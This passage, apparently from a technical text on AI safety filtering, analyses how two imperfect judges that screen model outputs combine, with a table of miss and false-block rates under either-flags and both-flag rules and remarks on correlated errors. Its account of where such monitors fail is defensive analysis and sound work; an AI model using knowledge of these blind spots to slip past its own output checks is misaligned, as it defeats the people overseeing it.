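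Most general-purpose systems have to rely on several imperfect checks. *PGuard* (2026) describes using a judge that needs little compute to score every token and a stronger one to examine only what the first flags. How much a second judge helps depends on how the system combines the verdicts and on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two judges misses 10% of violations and falsely blocks 5% of compliant texts. The ranges below for the first rule follow from Ray's bounds, and those for the second follow by the same reasoning.

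| The system blocks if | Misses, if errors are independent | Possible range | False blocks, if errors are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge flags the text | 1% | 0–10% | 9.75% | 5–10% |
| Both judges flag the text | 19% | 10–20% | 0.25% | 0–5% |

Judges trained on similar data probably fail on many of the same texts, so the figures that assume independent errors likely understate the first rule's misses. Theorem 2 also limits every combination of judges that uses the same information. A second judge that receives only the sentence about the museum still lacks the date, but a simple program with access to the museum's calendar can check the claim.
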